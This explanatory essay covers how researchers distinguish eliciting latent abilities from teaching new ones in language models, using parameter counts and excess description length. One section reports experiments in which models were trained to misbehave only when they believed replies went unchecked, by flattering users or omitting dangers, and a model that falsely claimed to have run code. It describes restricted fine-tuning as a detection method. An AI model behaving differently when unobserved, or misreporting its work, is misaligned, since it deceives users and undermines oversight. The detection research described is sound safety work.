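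The weakly known facts in Gekhman's experiment are a closer match for knowledge that a base model has but doesn't use. After fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples, the model answered at most 17 per cent of new questions about such facts correctly, whichever category the examples came from. Some of those facts were probably lucky guesses, so the true recovery rate may be higher. But the measured rate is far below the nearly complete recovery in password-locked models. This suggests that access to much unused knowledge depends on how strongly the model stored each fact, and that no single change can make all of it available.

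## Measuring elicitation and teaching in bits and parameters

Greenblatt and colleagues knew what their password-locked models could do because they had hidden the ability themselves, but researchers don't have that knowledge about an ordinary model. Elizabeth Donoway, a physicist at Berkeley, and two teams of co-authors have tried to tell elicitation from teaching by measuring how much training has to change the model. If a model already has an ability, a small change should be enough to bring it out. They measured the change first in trained parameters and later in bits.

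### Counting trained parameters

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway's team trained a few randomly chosen parameters of a pretrained model, left the rest unchanged, and compared the result with full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50 per cent of the performance gap between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned models, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent.

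A logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters and the share of the gap recovered. With round numbers chosen to match those ranges, one such curve for $P$ parameters is

$$g(P) = \frac{1}{1+(100/P)^{0.64}}$$

The curve gives a recovered share of the gap of 19 per cent for 10 parameters, 50 per cent for 100, 81 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the ratio of recovered to unrecovered gap by about 4.4. The curve is smooth, so it has no point at which elicitation stops and teaching begins.

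Ten parameters stored at 16 bits each hold at most 160 bits, enough to store the answers to 80 four-option questions. A gain that extends to thousands of new questions must therefore come mostly from what was already in the model, though part of the gain may still come from learning the format. The parameter counts are upper bounds, because a more careful choice of parameters might achieve the same gain with fewer.

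Experiments in 2026 showed how far the counts depend on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91 per cent on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters. These take up 26 bytes, about as much as thirty two-digit answers. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), reinforcement learning on a random 0.05 per cent of the weights roughly matched full training in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Performance dropped sharply at 0.01 per cent, which is still 50,000 to 150,000 parameters, far more than the 13 that were enough in the other experiment on some of the same kind of problems. The models differed in size, and the 13 parameters belonged to an adapter, where one number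 can change many weights at once.

A comparison with untrained networks would show how much pretraining contributes to the small number of parameters needed. The nearest thing to one is in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), where each trainable number moves the weights along a random direction. A very small pretrained language model learned to classify film reviews with about 1,800 to 2,600 directions, or 0.43 to 0.62 per cent of the parameters those directions could change. Two small networks trained from scratch needed 14 to 32 per cent. But the tasks, training budgets and criteria for success all differed, so according to the paper the ratio should not be read as a controlled result.

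### From loss to bits

Donoway and colleagues counted information instead of parameters, using a measure they call excess description length (EDL). Its calculation starts from the ordinary training loss. If a model gives the correct label a probability $p$, its loss on that label is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 50 per cent, 2 bits at 25 per cent and about 0.1 bits at 93 per cent. This is also the length of the best code for the label when sender and receiver both know the model's probabilities.

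Suppose that Alice has a set of questions with their labels, and Bob has only the questions. Both have identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Alice uses the model's predictions to encode the first label and sends it. Bob decodes it with his copy, both train on the example, and their models stay identical. Alice encodes the second label with the updated model, and so on. Because each label is encoded before the model trains on it, this is called prequential coding, from "predictive" and "sequential". The whole message costs

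$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on question $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the model's parameters after the first $i-1$ examples. MDL is short for minimum description length.

Some of this cost never goes away. Even the fully trained model, with parameters $\theta^*$, needs an average of $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ bits for each new label. Subtracting that from every term leaves

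$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

On a graph, EDL is the area between the loss curve for the first pass through the data and the final test loss. Alice and Bob can keep training on the same labels without sending anything more, so further passes affect EDL only by changing the final test loss.

In an invented example, two models both start with a loss of 1 bit per label and end at 0.1. Comparing their scores before and after training would show no difference, but their EDLs differ greatly. The first model has losses of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 on its first three examples and 0.1 from then on, so its EDL is $0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.4$ bits. The second improves evenly over 1,000 examples. Its loss averages 0.45 bits above the final value, so its EDL is about 450 bits.

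The table shows EDL in bits if each model trains once through a set of a given size.

| Labels | Fast learner, total | Fast learner, per label | Slow learner, total | Slow learner, per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.014 | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 1.4 | 0.003 | 113 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.001 | 450 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.0001 | 450 | 0.045 |

With ten labels, the slow learner has the lower EDL because it has learned almost nothing. A low EDL therefore suggests elicitation only if performance has improved a lot. EDL per label is more informative, since it falls steadily for the fast learner but rises for the slow one until that learner has mastered the task. Donoway and colleagues treat the fall as the mark of elicitation and the rise as the mark of teaching.

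They explain the rise with a task made up of many separate concepts, where the model must encounter each concept once. If there are 100 equally common concepts, EDL per example peaks after about 179 examples. Early in training, most examples introduce a new concept, but the model still fails on the concepts it has not yet encountered. Late in training, most examples repeat a concept the model has already learned.

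### What counts as information

Training on random labels teaches a model nothing that helps on new questions. If the model starts by giving four possible labels equal probability, 1,000 labels take 2,000 bits to send. Sending another 1,000 with the trained model would also take 2,000 bits, so EDL is zero. This holds however long training continues, which gives experimenters a simple check, though EDL can turn negative if the model memorises the training labels and gets worse at predicting new ones.

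The same feature means that EDL misses facts learned by rote. A model that memorises 800 seven-digit medical identifiers has taken in up to 23 bits for each, more than 18,000 bits in all. If this doesn't help it with any other identifier, its EDL on new terms is about zero, even though by ordinary standards it has learned 800 facts. EDL therefore suits skills such as multiplication much better than rote facts of the sort Gekhman's team taught.

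Donoway and colleagues use another toy model to explain how a single example can have a large effect. A learner considers $m$ possible rules, only one of which predicts the label it sees. They write that the label removes $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty about the rule while adding at most its own entropy to EDL, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no label. Their arithmetic isn't quite right. If only one of 1,024 rules predicts "yes", the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so that label takes 10 bits to send and removes 10 bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no label can't supply more than 1 bit on average, and here the average is only about 0.01 bits because "yes" is so rare.

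The conclusion still holds in a simpler form, because a model can reuse the same bit. Suppose fine-tuning must settle whether the model gives the true answer or the popular one. The label on one yes-or-no question where the two differ supplies the single bit needed, and that bit improves the model's predictions on every later question where they differ. Ten labels with four options each can supply up to 20 bits, enough to pick one rule out of a million. But on most easy questions the true answer is also the popular one, so those labels give no information about which rule to follow.

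A rule that applies only to rare inputs adds little to EDL. If it saves 1 bit on 2 per cent of questions, the average saving is 0.02 bits per question, though the rule may matter greatly to people who ask those questions. A low EDL on a broad test therefore doesn't rule out a large change in one narrow area, such as hazardous biology.

Format learning can make teaching look like elicitation. Suppose a model's answers take 3 extra bits to encode at first because it doesn't know the format, which it learns evenly over ten examples. They take another 2 bits because it lacks the skill, which takes 1,000 examples to learn. EDL per example is then about 1.5 bits with a training set of ten, 0.25 with 100 and 1.0 with 1,000. Anyone who stopped at 100 would see a falling curve and conclude the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer,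 or teaching the format beforehand. Hase used trivial questions for a similar purpose, but compared accuracy at a single number of examples rather than the shape of a curve.

### Changing what the model knows beforehand

The experiments in *Bits That Count* (2026) covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues write in their theoretical paper that the models included TinyStories-1B and Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The two patterns appeared across models and tasks. In many cases of elicitation, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance, while teaching took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero.

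The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed a model's prior knowledge. In one, researchers taught a model to multiply in operator notation, as in "12 × 7", and then measured how much information it needed for a related task. The earlier training reduced the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100 and turned the rising curve into a falling one. This shows that prior knowledge can produce the elicitation pattern, at least in arithmetic. Because the researchers added the skill themselves, the change in the curve can't be due to some unknown difference between two models.

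A falling curve can come from an easy new rule as well as from prior knowledge. A model could learn from very few examples to end every answer with the word "blue", even if it had never done so before. EDL measures how much a model still has to learn, which can be small because the model already knows nearly everything or because there is hardly anything to know.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found a similar dependence on the starting model, though it did not control what the model knew. Training on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length, recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though their loss on held-out text fell. EDL is calculated from losses, so a model can absorb generalisable bits by getting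 better at predicting the words of a solution, without solving more problems.

### Bits per parameter

Dividing EDL by the number of trained parameters gives the average amount of information each parameter must absorb. Donoway and colleagues report that small adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and at more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. By these figures, a rank-16 adapter for one large matrix, with about 262,000 parameters, would reach its limit at 2,600 to 26,000 bits for elicitation and at more than 262,000 bits for teaching.

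The teaching value is of the same order as an independent estimate. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The elicitation value is harder to explain. If a parameter can store one bit when a model learns to multiply, it should not be full at a tenth of a bit when fine-tuning only elicits that skill from a model that already has it. Donoway and colleagues say that elicitation requires less information, which explains why EDL is small but not why a small adapter should fail. They leave the theoretical basis of the thresholds open.

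A more likely explanation is that elicitation is limited by how far the trained parameters can move the model in the right direction, not by how much they can store. Suppose a model needs 1.4 bits to choose the right behaviour, but producing that behaviour requires a change in a particular direction among billions of weights. A few randomly chosen parameters may barely move the model in that direction. If it takes 100 of them to move it far enough, the result is 0.014 bits per parameter, which is within the reported range, even though each parameter could store much more. This would also explain why 13 well-placed adapter parameters can do more than tens of thousands of randomly chosen weights.

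### Behaviours a model could produce but usually doesn't

Donoway also contributed to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), which used restricted training to look for hidden behaviour. The researchers trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave when the prompt implied that nobody would check the reply. For instance, one flattered users with faulty arguments and another left out obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks produced the behaviours no more often in these models than in control models. The researchers then trained a random 5 per cent of the available parameters on overt examples of each behaviour. All the models except one that left lists of tasks unfinished learned their own hidden behaviour almost as fully as with unrestricted training, but this was not true of the other models' behaviours.

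The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. A large automated search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When training was limited to 5 per cent of the adapter's parameters, the model reached 64 per cent of its unrestricted-training score on false claims about running code, and zero on the other two behaviours. This contrast appeared only at intermediate sizes, because the model learned none of the behaviours with too few parameters and all of them with the full adapter. The useful range was usually 3 to 25 per cent of the adapter. Even 5 per cent of the adapter for the single matrix above would be 13,000 parameters, far more than the 10 to 100 that recovered half the gap in the 2025 experiments.

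One of the control tasks shows that the amount of training needed depends on how close a behaviour is to what the model already tends to do, as well as on whether the model is capable of it. Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so openly with 5 per cent of the parameters, but needed at least 25 per cent to learn to answer English questions in Greek. Gemma can almost certainly write Greek, so it lacked the tendency rather than the ability. Kane and colleagues meant to study tendencies, but the same ambiguity affects any attempt to infer missing knowledge from a high count of bits or parameters. They also haven't established how often their method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

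### Why the number of bits isn't a property of the model

EDL depends on the training algorithm. If the fast learner in the example trained at a tenth of the speed, so that each of its first three losses occurred ten times, its EDL would be 14 bits instead of 1.4, even though it knew just as much at the start. Larger batches also raise EDL. A model that trains on 16 examples at a time has to encode all 16 labels before its first update, so even if that update cut the loss from 1 bit to 0.1, EDL would be 14.4 bits. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence a real fact about how efficiently methods learn, but it makes comparisons fair only between runs with the same settings.

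Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure allows any program that adapts the model, rather than fixing one algorithm. One of their methods is close to Alice and Bob's, in that the program contains training data that the model compressed as it learned. Their count includes the questions, whereas EDL treats the questions as known and counts only the labels. EDL's omission is serious for prompts with few examples, because Min's experiments suggest that much of the benefit of examples comes from the questions and layout.

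The shortest programs Vergara-Browne and colleagues found mostly contained compressed prompts, and they worked well. All the pretrained models tested scored below 30 per cent on GSM8K before adaptation, and a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2 per cent. But pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score, while the post-trained version improved little further beyond 10,000 bits. Post-training had included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers see no principled length below which adaptation counts as superficial, so they report the whole curve of score against program length.

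EDL has no such boundary either. Results of 1.4 bits and 450 bits for the same improvement are easy to classify, but 40 bits would be hard to interpret. Real cases may well fall in between, since a model needed only about four times as many questions to learn a medical identifier it had never produced as one it had produced occasionally.

Easy-to-hard generalisation also violates the theory's assumption that training and test questions come from the same source. Suppose the loss on easy labels falls from 0.5 bits to 0.1 during training, while the loss on hard test questions falls from 1.5 to 0.8. Every term in the sum is then negative, even though training reduced both losses. To apply EDL to Hase's experiments, researchers would have to calculate it on easy questions alone and measure the gain on hard ones separately. No one has published such a measurement.

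### What probes could add

Donoway and colleagues say that EDL doesn't measure "semantic or representation-level information". Three models could all need 1.4 bits even if one answers from a general truth signal, another from a separate signal for each subject, and the third by imitating a good student. Probes can locate a signal, but that doesn't show that training used it.

Probing and fine-tuning can be measured on the same scale, because a probe also learns from labels one at a time. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed measuring probes by code length, so that a property counts as easy to read only if a probe can learn it from little data. Researchers could calculate EDL for a truth probe on a frozen base model, then for fine-tuning the same model on the same labels. If the probe needed 300 bits to find the truth direction and fine-tuning needed only 2, fine-tuning would hardly be finding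 that direction from the labels as the probe does. It might be turning on a connection that pretraining had already built, or using something else. Similar numbers for both, layer by layer, would be consistent with fine-tuning finding the signal afresh from the examples, but wouldn't prove it.

In Ravfogel's toy experiments, a model memorised facts whether or not some of its training sequences were false, but it developed a truth direction only if some were. Researchers could therefore run a controlled test of whether the truth direction makes a few examples sufficient. They would train two models on the same facts, one with a truth direction and one without, and compare how many bits each needs to start answering questions correctly. If it does, the model with the truth direction should need far fewer bits, whereas equal numbers would mean that stored facts are enough.

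Code length may not be sensitive enough to detect small differences, though. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applied Voita and Titov's method to versions of CoVe, an older model that represents words in context, to look for information about sentence structure. The researchers could not tell apart the code lengths of versions with clearly different losses, from 1.9 to 2.5.
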